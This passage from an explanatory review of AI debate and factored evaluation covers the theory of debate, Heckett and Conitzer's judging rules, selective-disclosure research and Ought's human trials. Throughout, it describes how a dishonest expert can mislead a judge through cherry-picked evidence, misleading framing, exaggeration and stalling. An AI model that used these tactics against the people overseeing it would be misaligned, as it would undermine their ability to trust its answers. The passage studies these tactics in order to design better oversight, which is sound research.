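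The original answers $A$ and $B$ do not appear in the first line. In factored evaluation, an expert replying to a sub-question gains nothing from the judge's choice between Alaska and Bali. The invented replies below show how this could change the text the judge reads, assuming the judges in factored evaluation check replies well.

| The judge's question | Expert in factored evaluation | Alice, defending Alaska | Bob, defending Bali |
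|---|---|---|---|
| What is the best argument that Alaska is better than Bali? | You need no passport for Alaska, so you have nothing to wait or pay for. | Your passport won't arrive in time for Bali. | You won't have to change money in Alaska. |
| How strong is the argument that the passport won't arrive? | Weak, if you can leave in two weeks or later and will pay for faster service. | Strong. Without a passport you can't go at all. | Weak. Expedited service solves the problem. |
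| What should I ask next? | How soon do you have to leave? | What would you lose if the passport came late? | How long does expedited service take? |

Bob's remark about changing money is the same trick as the dishonest expert's objection about wood pulp in the Habakkuk case. It is true but weak, and it helps Bob only because he wants the case for Alaska to fail. An expert in factored evaluation has no reason to try this, because a weak remark would lose to the one about the passport and earn no reward. But the motive would return if the developers also rewarded the expert whenever the judge chose Bali.

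Even without that motive, the expert may exaggerate. The expert still wants this judge to prefer this reply, and "your passport won't arrive" may sound better than a more careful statement about waiting and paying. In factored evaluation, further sub-questions have to expose the exaggeration, whereas in a debate Bob has a reason to expose it himself.

Rewarding each reply separately also makes the judges' task harder. Irving and colleagues considered a form of debate with a new pair of debaters at each step, so that a later Alice would have no reason to defend an earlier Alice's lie. But the judge must then decide whether a statement in the middle of the debate was good. Similarly, an amateur can easily see who won a game of Go but will struggle to say which moves were mistakes.

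### Errors that nobody asks about

Christiano's main argument for debate was that it helps choose which sub-questions to train on. Training may never reach an error deep in a tree of sub-questions, but a debater who knows about the error and wants to win can steer the debate towards it.

Irving and colleagues use a question about prime numbers to explain how debate can check a very large count. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, one more than the true number. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to 78,499, so at least one of them is false. Bob points to a false one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Bob's choices matter because if the judge picked a half at random each time, the chance of reaching the error could be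 as low as about one in a million. But Bob has to know which half is wrong, and with some arguments neither debater can tell.

Irving's related reason was that debates can be shorter. Suppose there are a thousand possible destinations and the judge can compare any two. A judge who splits up the question without an opponent's help could run a knockout tournament, which takes ten rounds. In a debate, Alice names a place and Bob names a better one if it exists. The judge then needs only one comparison, and Alice can win only by naming the best place. Bob chooses his challenge from the 999 other places, so the judge doesn't have to think of the right one.

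This advantage is smaller against Ought's scheme, in which the model proposes the destinations and the judge compares only two. According to Irving and colleagues, it disappears if the developers train the part of the system that asks the sub-questions to expose inconsistencies in the answers.

It also matters little whether the judge or the debaters formally choose the sub-question. As Christiano pointed out, a judge who has run out of ideas can ask "What subquestion should I ask next?" A judge who has forgotten about passports can learn about them this way in either scheme. In factored evaluation, the expert earns a reward only if the judge recognises the suggested question as the more useful one. In debate, Bob can suggest a question that looks pointless, as long as it later helps him win.

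An opponent who looks for weak points can also cause problems. Wei Dai imagined Alice defending an answer that rests on many pieces of weak evidence, and honestly stating how confident she is in each. Even if she is well calibrated, she will be too confident about some of them, and Bob can spend all his time finding the worst case and attack only that. Dai also worried that short debates favour answers with short defences. If the task is to write a program, for example, showing that it is fast takes less time than showing that it is well designed. Irving replied that one could also call this a bias towards answers "that we can be confident of", and that it was unclear which description was more accurate.

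### What ideal debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues' hopes for debate depend on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Whether this holds for people and real models is an empirical question. To see how much debate could achieve in principle, they replaced the human judge with a computer program that never makes mistakes but has limited time, and gave the debaters unlimited computing power.

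The judge's time may grow only as a polynomial in the length of the question, such as its square or cube. Alone, this judge can settle the problems in the class that computer scientists call P. If one expert supplies an answer that the judge can check, like a completed Sudoku, the judge can settle the problems in the larger class NP. With two debaters, Alice wins if

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

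Here $q$ is the question, $H$ is the judge, and the $x$'s are the debaters' statements in turn. In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further reply, and so on until the judge agrees with her. If the number of statements can also grow as a polynomial, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves if both sides play perfectly.

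The judge would not have to read much. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe a debate in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. For a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge needs to read only 23 bits: 20 to learn which gate Bob chose, and three for that gate's two inputs and its output. They prove that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

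Irving and colleagues describe the comparison with complexity classes as an analogy and do not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. An honest debater in their scheme might need an exponential number of steps, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) reduced to a polynomial number in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should focus on learning, though it calls it "tempting" to conclude that people could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems. This criticism of the 2018 result seems right to me, since a winning strategy for the honest debater is of little use if training never finds it.

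### Does the judge have to find the breakdown?

The strong version of the decomposition assumption requires the judge to find the sub-questions, so it fails for the holiday judge, who had forgotten about the passport. The weak version may still hold, because it requires only that a checkable breakdown exists.

In his 2020 reply to Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Shah argued that amplification needs the strong version because a human does the splitting during training, while debate needs only the weak version because the debaters do it. As in the debates that Li and colleagues study, Bob disputes one of Alice's sub-claims at a time until the judge can check one directly. This works only if Bob has to attack something Alice said. If he can ignore her case and build an endless one of his own, the debate may never reach a statement the judge can check.

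Demski thought even the weak version assumed too much, because not every correct answer has a checkable breakdown. Suppose it will rain in Alaska on every day of the holiday. "Bali" may then be the better answer, but nobody can show this in advance, so the most a judge can hope for is the answer the available evidence supports.

Shah's own argument relied on the assumption that every bad argument has a defeater. He first thought this implied the weak version, but later conceded that it did not seem to. The judge might be able to reject every bad argument for Alaska even if nobody has a good argument for Bali.

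Demski also proposed a different reward. The judge would score each statement as soon as a debater made it. A debater would gain one point for an apparently decisive defeater, and the debater whose argument it defeated would lose two. If the opponent has a convincing reply with probability $p$, a defeater that convinces the judge is worth on average

$$1 - 2p,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is below one half. An Alice who expects Bob to know about expedited passports would therefore concede instead of bringing up the passport. This removes the gamble that made the holiday example look strange.

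Shah objected that the same reward can lead an honest debater to stay silent. Suppose Alice falsely claims that Indonesia has closed its borders to tourists. Bob could correct her, but if he expects her to invent a convincing reply more than half the time, he does better to concede, and her false claim goes uncorrected. Shah also argued that if every honest argument has a convincing dishonest reply, no way of scoring can make honesty the only stable strategy. Demski admitted that the benefit he had claimed for his scoring needed "some pretty weird assumptions" at best.

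### Taking the best defeater on trust

Shah's tree requires the judge to trust the reply to "What is the best defeater to X?" Whether the judge can do so depends first on who replies. If X is "go to Bali", Alice wants to give the strongest objection she can find, because she may lose the debate with a weak one, whereas Bob would rather give a weak objection.

So the judge can trust Alice's motives on this question, but also has to trust her ability. Shah's argument assumes optimal play, in which Alice would have used a better objection if there had been one, so the judge can treat the lack of a better objection as evidence that none exists. But the judge can't tell whether Alice is playing optimally. Demski was uneasy about a similar requirement in the 2018 theory, where the judge must accept claims about large computations until somebody disputes them, on the assumption that at least one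 debater is honest.

The holiday debate has a gap of this kind. It takes place in February, during Bali's rainy season, but neither debater mentions rain. A judge who thought the passport was the best objection to Bali would book the trip once Bob had answered it. Using two copies of one model keeps the debaters evenly matched, but if Alice doesn't know about the rain, Bob probably doesn't either.

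## Two economists and one decision: a rule for weighing opposing arguments

Even when both experts have given the judge their best arguments and every statement in them is true, the judge still has to use those arguments to choose an answer. Picking the side whose arguments look stronger can favour the wrong answer every time, so Heckett and Conitzer (2025) look for better rules in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*.

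The judge is a politician considering whether to raise the national minimum wage. The politician wants to know whether productivity has usually risen or fallen after such increases, but has no time to study them all. Two economists know every case. One wants the increase, the other opposes it, and each cares only about winning. Each submits four past cases as evidence for their side. The politician checks all eight, and an economist loses immediately if any of their cases doesn't support their side.

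In the main example, the politician believes there have been 40 increases, spread over 200 historical periods such as "Japan, 1960-1980". Productivity moved one way after 32 of them and the other way after 8, but the politician doesn't know which way was more common. Both economists can easily find four cases, so the politician learns nothing when they do. But the economist on the right side has more cases to choose from, and a rule can reward that. For example, the politician could announce a preference for countries with seven letters in their names. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with 32 cases is more likely to have some that qualify.

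### The model

A scenario $s$ specifies which cases each economist can truthfully show. The politician knows the probability $P(s)$ of each scenario but not which one is real. Before hearing any evidence, the politician publicly commits to a rule $M$, which gives the probability that the first economist wins for each pair of selections the economists might submit. The economists then choose their selections at the same time, playing as well as they can. Heckett and Conitzer study one version in which each economist knows what the other could show, and another in which each knows only their own evidence and whether they are on the right side.

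The error of a rule is the probability that the wrong economist wins:

$$e(M) = \sum_s P(s)\,\Pr(\text{the wrong economist wins in } s \text{ under } M).$$

### Ten cases and a deck of cards

A smaller, invented example shows how a rule can help. Suppose productivity rose after eight of ten increases, by 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 per cent, and fell after the other two, by 6 and 5 per cent. It usually rose, and the average change was a 0.5 per cent gain.

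Each economist may show two cases. One shows the two rises of 3 per cent, and the other the two falls. The falls look more impressive, and the four cases average a loss of 1.25 per cent. A politician who goes by the more impressive evidence, or by the average, picks the wrong side.

Heckett and Conitzer's ranking rule does better. The ten increases form 45 possible pairs. The politician writes each pair on two cards, one for each economist, then shuffles all 90 cards and publishes the order. The economist who can show the card nearest the top wins. The economist with eight cases can truthfully use 28 cards, and the economist with two cases only one. Each of these 29 cards is equally likely to be the highest, so the right economist wins with probability 28/29, or about 97%.

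The rule depends only on which economist has more changes to show, not on how large the changes are. If the two falls had been 20 per cent each, the average change would have been a loss of 2.4 per cent, and a politician who cared about the average would almost always choose wrongly. The general model lets the politician define the right side in other ways, but the low error rates depend on the right side usually having more options.

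### How low the error can go

If the right economist has $m$ possible selections and the wrong one has $n$, the ranking rule has an average error of

$$\frac{n}{m+n}.$$

If the right economist has 32 cases to choose from, the wrong one has 8, and each shows one, the chance of error is 20%. If each shows four, the right economist has 35,960 possible selections and the wrong one has 70. The right economist's advantage grows from fourfold to more than five hundredfold, and the chance of error falls to about 0.2%.

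If the economists know each other's evidence, the politician can do better still. The politician randomly highlights about 0.45% of all possible selections, separately for each economist. A highlighted selection beats one that isn't highlighted, and a coin flip decides in advance which selection wins in each pair of highlighted ones. The right economist has about 162 highlighted selections to use on average, while the wrong economist has none about 73% of the time. If the wrong economist does present a highlighted selection, the right economist only needs to find one that beats it. Heckett and Conitzer prove that a rule of this kind can pick the right economist at least 99.99% of the time.

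In this version, the achievable error falls faster than the reciprocal of any polynomial in $m/n$. This doesn't hold in general when the economists know only their own evidence, because in some of those games every rule has an error of at least $n/2m$. Even with shared knowledge, if the right side has only one and a half times as many options as the other, there are games in which every rule errs at least one time in six.

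Giving the right expert more evidence can even make the decision less accurate. Suppose the right expert holds paper whenever the other holds rock, scissors whenever the other holds paper, and rock whenever the other holds scissors. A rule that picks the winner as in rock-paper-scissors never errs. If the right expert instead always holds all three, they can no longer tell what the other holds, and every rule errs at least one time in six.

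Finding the best rule is hard in general. A computer can work out the error of a given rule in time polynomial in the size of the game's description, but deciding whether any rule has no error is NP-complete, so a fast method for deciding this would give one for every problem in NP. The best rule may also have to leave some outcomes to chance. In one small game, a rule with coin flips has an error of 5%, while every rule that always names a definite winner has an error of at least 5.6%. The politician can avoid the search by shuffling cards, but the full example would need about 129 million cards.

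### Correcting for selection

The politician went wrong with the ten cases by treating four chosen cases as if they were a fair sample. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, calculate the size of this mistake for a judge who updates correctly on each fact but ignores the fact that a debater chose it. Suppose the facts are independent pieces of evidence, and measure their strength in log-odds, so that the judge can simply add them up. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total strengths of the evidence that each side left out, then

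$$\text{correct log-odds} - \text{judge's log-odds} = R_1 - R_2.$$

If all 40 cases in the politician's example were equally strong, the four shown by each side would cancel out. The judge's view would not change, even though one side had 28 more cases it hadn't shown and the other had only 4. The ranking rule helps because a card near the top suggests that the economist had many to choose from.

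A judge who knows how much evidence an expert holds can tell how much the expert has left out. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, studies a single expert who drops unfavourable observations so that the rest look like data from a better state of the world. Checking that data are real is easier than checking that they are complete, but dropping observations shrinks the dataset, so the deception fails if the judge knows its original size. If the judge doesn't know, an expert with a lot of data can pass for one with less data and a better case.

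Another remedy works even if the judge never corrects for selection. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, give an example in which one fifth of the observations have the value 9 and the rest have the value 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate shows only 9s and the other only 4s. If both show the same number of observations, the judge sees an average of 6.5. If both instead get the same number of slots, each assigned in advance to one observation and left empty if the advocate withholds it, the first advocate fills a fifth of their slots and the second fills four fifths. The judge then sees the true average of 5. This works for large bodies of evidence if both advocates draw on the same kind, but it fails if they can use the space from empty slots for their favourite observations.

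### When the best argument is weak

The best-argument question from the Habakkuk case invites selection, which also makes a disappointing reply informative. Suppose every answer has at least a weak argument in its favour, and the expert always gives the strongest one available. A weak reply then tells the judge that the expert had nothing stronger:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{weak reply})}{\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid\text{weak reply})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{nothing stronger}\mid\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{nothing stronger}\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

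Suppose 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones have a strong argument for them. A judge who starts at even odds and hears a weak argument for an answer should move to odds of 20 to 70 that the answer is right, or a probability of about 22%. A weak argument can therefore lower the probability of the answer it supports, even if the argument is true.

Many people reason this way. In *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) asked 723 participants to judge whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, averaged more or less than five inches. Two contestants could see the sticks, and each showed one. One contestant was rewarded for a verdict of "longer", the other for "shorter". A six-inch stick is weak evidence for "longer". If it is the longest of the five, the other four must average more than 4.75 inches, with none above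 six, for the overall average to exceed five.

Before judging, participants said which stick they expected a contestant to show. Two thirds expected the strongest one. After seeing weak evidence, these participants' belief in the contestant's side averaged 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral, while the other participants' belief averaged 50.1. Barnett and colleagues did not assign these expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

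The inference is stronger when better evidence would have been easy to get. Chikina and Pegden (2022), in *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence*, use blurry photographs of Bigfoot as an example. Each new one shows that people are looking hard for the animal, which makes the lack of a clear photograph stronger evidence that Bigfoot doesn't exist. They prove that more weak evidence can make a claim less likely if we are unsure enough at the start about how much interest the claim attracts.

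A weak best argument can mislead the judge, as in the Habakkuk case. This can happen if the right answer rests on many modest arguments, like the eight rises in productivity, or if a dishonest expert presents a weak argument as the best.

### Why a reply can depend on the argument it answers

An expert's choice of reply is informative too. In Glazer and Rubinstein's *Debates and Decisions* (2001), a listener must choose between two outcomes. Five equally important aspects each favour one or the other, and the right outcome is the one most of them favour. The debaters know all five and cannot lie, but the listener can hear only two arguments in total.

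There are 32 possible combinations. If the listener hears only one debater and accepts any two arguments, the listener chooses wrongly in 10 of them. The best rule for a single speaker makes 4 mistakes, and the best rule for two debaters who speak at the same time makes 5. The best rules of all let one debater answer the other, and make only 3. This is one of them:

| First debater's argument | Replies that win for the second debater |
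|---|---|
| Aspect 1 | Aspect 2 |
| Aspect 2 | Aspect 3 or 5 |
| Aspect 3 | Aspect 4 |
| Aspect 4 | Aspect 2 or 5 |
| Aspect 5 | Aspect 1 or 4 |

Neither aspect 1 nor aspect 3 defeats the other, although the two are equally good evidence. If the first debater opens with aspect 1, the second would win by showing that aspect 2 favours their side. If the second replies with aspect 3 instead, aspect 2 must favour the first debater, who now has two aspects to the second's one. The second debater is right only if both remaining aspects favour their side, so the first is right with probability 75%. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in this setting has a pair of arguments like this, in which neither defeats the other.

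Glazer and Rubinstein suspected that people treat replies in a similar way. They asked 38 students how to answer evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok. The students could choose equally good evidence of improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. Replying with Brussels may sound like an admission that the evidence from Manila doesn't help. The surveys were small, and the economists asked for more experiments.

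People can't easily state or follow a rule like the one in the table. If the rule may only distinguish Far Eastern cities from the others, the best version with a reply leads to 7 mistakes. Asking one speaker for two cities from the same group leads to only 4, so adding an opponent doesn't help unless the judge can interpret the replies.

The mistakes disappear if the first debater names three aspects without proving them and the second wins by showing that one is false. The listener then has to check at most one aspect. The 2018 debate proposal uses the same idea when Bob points to the false number in Alice's count of primes.

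### What changes with free text

Debaters who write free text can make such broad claims, but the judge often can't check the disputed part. Although a false case loses immediately in Heckett and Conitzer's example, a paragraph about the minimum wage can misrepresent a case without stating anything false. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even if the verdict is right and every claim is accurate, debaters can influence the judge's other beliefs through what they include and how they frame it.

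True statements can also waste the judge's time. Kovařík and Carey construct questions in which a single fact seems to settle the matter until the opponent uses a turn to explain why it doesn't. A debater with enough such facts can keep raising them until the judge runs out of patience. In the minimum-wage debate, an economist might mention a banking crisis in the same year, and the opponent would have to show that it came too late to matter.

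Committing to a rule is also harder. The politician has to keep the promise about the cards even when the losing economist's cases look far more convincing. Most judges of free text are supposed to respond to what they read, and nobody can list every possible paragraph in advance and shuffle them. Even with such a list, the judge would have to recognise when two paragraphs make the same argument, because an economist with eight cases could describe each in a thousand ways.

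The most important assumption is that the right side has more arguments to choose from. Checking the cases makes this plausible for the economists, but a debater who can invent convincing arguments may have more of them than an honest opponent. If the wrong side had 32 usable arguments and the right side had 8, the ranking rule with one argument from each side would pick the wrong side 80% of the time.

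## Album and film reviews: trials with judges who never saw the text

The ranking rule in the minimum-wage example favours the right economist because that economist has more cases to show. Honest people arguing in free text may have a similar advantage over dishonest ones, but this has to be tested. Ought ran two sets of trials. In the first, in 2019, judges chose between two answers to a question about an album review. In the second, reported in January 2020, judges rated single steps in arguments about film reviews. The judges never saw a whole review, only what the experts wrote or quoted.

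People played every role because language models weren't yet good enough. When Ought trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to break estimation questions, such as how much all the world's beards weigh, into steps, its steps matched people's only 15% of the time.

### Two opinions of an album

The judge had to say what a reviewer for the music magazine Pitchfork thought of an album. Two experts had read the review. One answered honestly, and the other, whom Ought called malicious, gave a wrong answer that sounded plausible. The judge could read at most 650 characters, about a hundred words, and could ask the experts up to six questions. As in the Habakkuk demonstration, each question went to a new judge, who had to choose between the experts' two replies and could ask further questions under the same rules.

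The experts could make any other claim about the review, but they could not invent quotes or lie about where a quote appeared. The rule about position matters because it lets the judge read quotes in context. Suppose a review predicts that fans will call this the band's boldest record, and the next sentence says the fans will be wrong. The dishonest expert can truthfully quote the first sentence. The honest expert can respond by quoting the second, and the judge knows that it directly follows the first and isn't about another album discussed later in the review.

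More than 60 people took part, together spending more than 150 hours a week. Ought set the trials up as a game and expected participants who wanted to win to discover good questions to ask. They found some interesting tactics, but many suited only Pitchfork reviews under these rules. Ought wanted questions that would also help with something like choosing a career.

Several participants and staff wrote down the strategies that came up in the Habakkuk case as alternatives to the best-argument question, such as asking for a complete argument for each answer at the start. The simplest idea, from Paul Christiano and William Saunders, was to always ask the experts what procedure to use.

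This could go wrong if the honest expert suggests looking at what the final paragraph says about the album as a whole, and the dishonest expert suggests counting the favourable and unfavourable remarks about each song. Counting sounds more thorough, but it gives the wrong answer if the reviewer likes most of the songs and finds the album dull. A new judge then has to choose between the two procedures without having read any of the review. That may be easier than the original question, but it isn't guaranteed to be. Asking the experts how likely each answer is to be the better one has a similar problem, since a dishonest expert's probabilities are of little use unless the expert loses something by stating false ones.

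Ought's staff found it as hard as the participants did to find good strategies, and Ought concluded that a few people would have to work on the problem full-time, preferably with a background in probability and logic. This is discouraging for the strong version of the decomposition assumption, which relies on the judge to find the right sub-questions, especially since these participants had months of practice and the texts were only album reviews.

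Ought hoped to show that judges consistently choose the honest answer, even when the dishonest expert is very strong. By October 2019 it had not shown this, and it published no success rate. A rate would have been hard to interpret anyway, because Ought was trying to improve the setup and changed it a lot from week to week.

### The tree that did not finish

Some trials never produced an answer. In what Ought called an extreme example, 22 participants worked on 195 assignments covering 42 sub-questions. After more than two months, the first judge still had not chosen, although anyone allowed to read the review could have chosen in a few minutes.

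A tree doesn't have to be deep to reach this size. If the first judge asks six questions, and every judge below asks six more, a tree with $d$ levels of sub-questions contains

$$6 + 6^2 + \dots + 6^d$$

of them. That is 42 for two levels, 258 for three and 1,554 for four. Judges won't always use all six questions, but the experts can disagree about the reply to every sub-question, and each disagreement may need sub-questions of its own.

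Unfinished trees are useless for testing a strategy, so Ought introduced a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree to explore a single path down the tree, and each accepts the other's answers everywhere else. Suppose the judge has asked about the singing, the lyrics and the production, and the experts disagree about all three. They might agree to contest only the lyrics. A second judge then considers that dispute and asks more questions, and the experts again pick one to contest. With four levels, this takes five judges including the first one, compared with 1,555 for the full tree.

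Exploring only one branch saves work in the same way that debate does when Bob disputes only one of Alice's sub-claims in each round. It also carries the same risk, because the honest expert has to know which branch will expose the lie. If the experts explore the wrong one, a lie in another branch may go unexposed because the honest expert has agreed to yield there. A success is also harder to interpret, since the judges have coped with only one branch. Whether they would have coped with the others depends on how well the experts picked the difficult one.

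The tree can also stay small without agreement between experts. *ToE* (2026) describes how a language model can check a claim by splitting it into two to four sub-claims, then splitting a sub-claim further only if the evidence for a verdict on it looks too unreliable. But a dishonest expert wants the judge to be sure of something false, and this method would not split a sub-claim the judge was already sure of.

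### Six judgments in a row

A short branch can still end in the wrong answer through carelessness. Ought found that even skilled participants sometimes misread the question or the text, or selected the wrong answer by accident. To see how quickly such mistakes add up, suppose that a branch requires six judgments, that each is right with a probability of 95%, and that a single mistake ruins the result. The chance that all six are right is

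$$0.95^6 \approx 0.74.$$

So about one trial in four would go wrong even though every judge is good at the task.

Ought's answer was to give the same question to several people and let them vote. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.95^3 + 3 \times 0.95^2 \times 0.05 \approx 0.993.$$

The chance that all six majorities are right is then $0.993^6$, or about 96%. This takes 18 judgments instead of six, which is feasible for a single branch, but tripling the work would have made the two-month tree even more impractical.

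The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, both between steps and among the three people voting on the same step. The second assumption is more doubtful, because a person who clicks on the wrong answer usually does so alone, but all three voters see the same misleading quote. Suppose that five of the steps are as before, but for the sixth the dishonest expert has found a quote that persuades 60% of its readers. A single judge gets this step right 40% of the time, a majority of three 35%, and a majority of nine 27%. Over the whole branch, voting in threes raises the chance of a correct result only from 31% to 34%.

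Voting therefore protects the judge against accidents much better than against the dishonest expert, who is looking for a step of exactly this kind.

### Rating one step of an argument

The film-review trial tested this more directly. Ought published the results as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. The trial resembled the strategy of asking for a complete argument in advance, but with one claim instead of two rival answers. The judges answered a version of the question "How strong is that argument?", and Ought used their replies to classify the claim as true or false.

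An expert read a randomly selected film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true or at least 90% confident that it was false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using sub-claims that were each supported by quotes. A second expert who had also read the review tried to undermine each step, but could use only quotes.

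Ought tested every claim in three versions. At depth 0, the judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotes for and against it. Depth 2 added the sub-claims, and each judge saw only one step of the argument, whereas the judge in a debate usually reads the whole exchange before deciding. Some judges estimated how likely a sub-claim was, given the quotes. Others estimated how likely the main claim was, assuming that all the sub-claims were true. They replied with a percentage and a short explanation.

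The experts prepared 51 of these trees, and 49 of them received at least four judgments on every step. Of those 49 claims, 24 were true and 25 were false. Ought collected 2,722 judgments, including 1,552 about the 207 steps in the depth-2 versions. Those versions averaged about four steps per argument and seven or eight judgments per step.

To turn the percentages into a verdict, Ought used a weakest-link rule, under which one bad step is enough to sink a claim:

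$$\text{accept the claim if}\quad \min_i \, Q_p(\text{judgments of step } i) > \tau.$$

Here $Q_p$ is the $p$-th percentile of the judgments and $\tau$ is a threshold. If four judges give a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the median is 25% and the 25th percentile is 17.5%. A low percentile gives more weight to the judges who doubt the step. The rule is strict because Ought cared most about not accepting false claims.

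### How much the settings mattered

People who saw only the claims could not tell which were true. Their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to pick one or the other they got 20 of the 51 right. Whatever the judges achieved at depths 1 and 2 must therefore have come from the arguments. These are Ought's main results:

| What the judges saw | Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
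|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0: the claim alone | 72nd, 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Depth 1: quotes for and against | 30th, 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Depth 2: one step of a longer argument | 1st, 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The first two rows cover all 51 trees, and the last row covers 49. Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. The first row gives an idea of how much this hindsight raised the scores, since judges who knew nothing about the film still reached 55%. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. At depth 2 the method scored 69%, but it rejected more than half of the true claims.

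Other settings at depth 2 did worse. Accuracy was 59% with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, and 55% with the median and a threshold of 75%. In both cases only 60% of the accepted claims were true, not much better than accepting claims at random, since about half of all the claims were true.

The setting that did best used the 1st percentile of seven or eight judgments, which is practically the lowest of them. An average depth-2 argument received about 32 judgments, and a single one well below 23% was usually enough to reject the claim. Each judge therefore had something like a veto, which is nearly the opposite of majority voting.

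A veto probably worked better than a majority vote because the judges leaned towards believing what they read. On most steps their average estimate was above 50%, even for claims the experts had written to be false. If most judges make the same mistake, a majority vote repeats it, while a veto lets the few who noticed it prevail. The judges also disagreed widely about individual steps. Some true claims convinced nearly everyone, but there was no false claim that nearly everyone rejected.

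A simpler comparison suggests that the judges picked up a real difference between arguments for true and false claims. At least one step had a 25th percentile below 25% in nine of the 25 arguments for false claims, but in only one of the arguments for true ones. This cut-off is somewhat arbitrary too, but the difference is large enough that I would be surprised if it were all chance. Still, the other 16 arguments for false claims had no step that low.

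Factored evaluation is supposed to let judges settle harder questions as the tree gets deeper, so the most important comparison is between depth 1 and depth 2. The trial was inconclusive on this comparison. Accepting 10 of 24 true claims is hardly different from accepting 9 of 25, and some depth-2 judges had an advantage because they could read up to 600 characters, while depth-1 judges could read only 400.

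Ought listed further problems. Its own staff, who knew the purpose of the experiment, wrote the claims, and the same person wrote both a claim and the argument for it. They chose claims that suited small trees. There weren't enough participants, so many people rated several steps of the same argument. Ought asked them whether this had affected their judgment and dropped the replies of those who said it had.

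It is hard to say how the judges would have done with two rival answers. A general tendency to believe claims might do less harm there, because it would favour both answers. The film judges saw quotes from both sides but had to give their verdict as a number, and people may mean quite different things by the same number. *ART* (2026) describes a claim-checking method in which a language model judges arguments both singly and in pairs. The model first rates from 0 to 1 how compelling an argument is. It then compares an argument for the claim with one against it and picks the stronger or calls a tie, and the method uses this comparison to correct the ratings.

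### What a short quote leaves out

To find out why the judges made mistakes, Ought reviewed the errors at the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted twelve true claims that the method had rejected and nine false claims that it had accepted, although the published precision of 60% implies eight false claims accepted.

One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Read on their own, these suggest teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, and other remarks in the review made this clear, such as a mention that one activist was a college graduate. But the second expert could not fit these remarks into a 200-character rebuttal.

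Ought describes such cases with two probabilities. Given only the quote, the false claim is more than 60% likely. Given the whole review, it is less than 10% likely. In terms of odds, the rest of the review has to be at least

$$\frac{0.6/0.4}{0.1/0.9} = 13.5$$

times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. This evidence may be spread thinly. Suppose it consists of eight independent remarks, each only 1.4 times as likely if the activists are adults. Together they are strong enough, because $1.4^8$ is about 14.8. But a judge who sees only one of them moves from 60% to about 52% and still thinks that the claim is more likely true than false. The honest side has plenty of evidence in this example and can't show it, because each piece looks feeble by itself. In some cases a slightly longer quote of around 300 characters would have been enough. In others the relevant context ran through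 a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

A more common error, which contributed to eight of the nine cases, was to overlook that some evidence was missing. Ought's example is the claim that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world although China had banned the film. The argument's four sub-claims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. None of them was that the reviewer was glad about the *political statement*, though together they sound like a good case. The reviewer was actually pleased that the film's artistic treatment of history was finding an audience.

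The second expert could see the gap but couldn't point it out, because the flaw was in the reasoning and no sentence in the review says "this argument doesn't follow". In the album trials, the honest expert could have explained such a flaw in a few words, and Ought proposed allowing such rebuttals in future film trials. A rival answer would probably have helped too. If the judges had been choosing between "glad that its politics reached the world" and "glad that its art reached the world", they would have known which detail to look for. The best argument for the first answer would have had to address that detail, which four general remarks about politics would not have done.

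The example also shows that single steps were still too complicated, a problem Ought counted in eight of the nine cases too. Splitting up the argument was supposed to give each judge a simple task, but the judges still had to weigh fine points of wording and decide whether four statements together supported a fifth.

Indirect evidence was the most common reason the method rejected true claims, accounting for six of the twelve cases. One review describes a woman called Ruth who has to deal with an old racist at work, gets stuck in traffic behind a truck belching smoke, and has the plot of her new book spoiled by a stranger in a bar. A reader of the whole paragraph can tell that the reviewer likes the film, but the reviewer never says so in any one sentence, so an expert limited to short quotes has nothing convincing to show. The same difficulty protected the claim about the activists, but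 here it hurts the side telling the truth.

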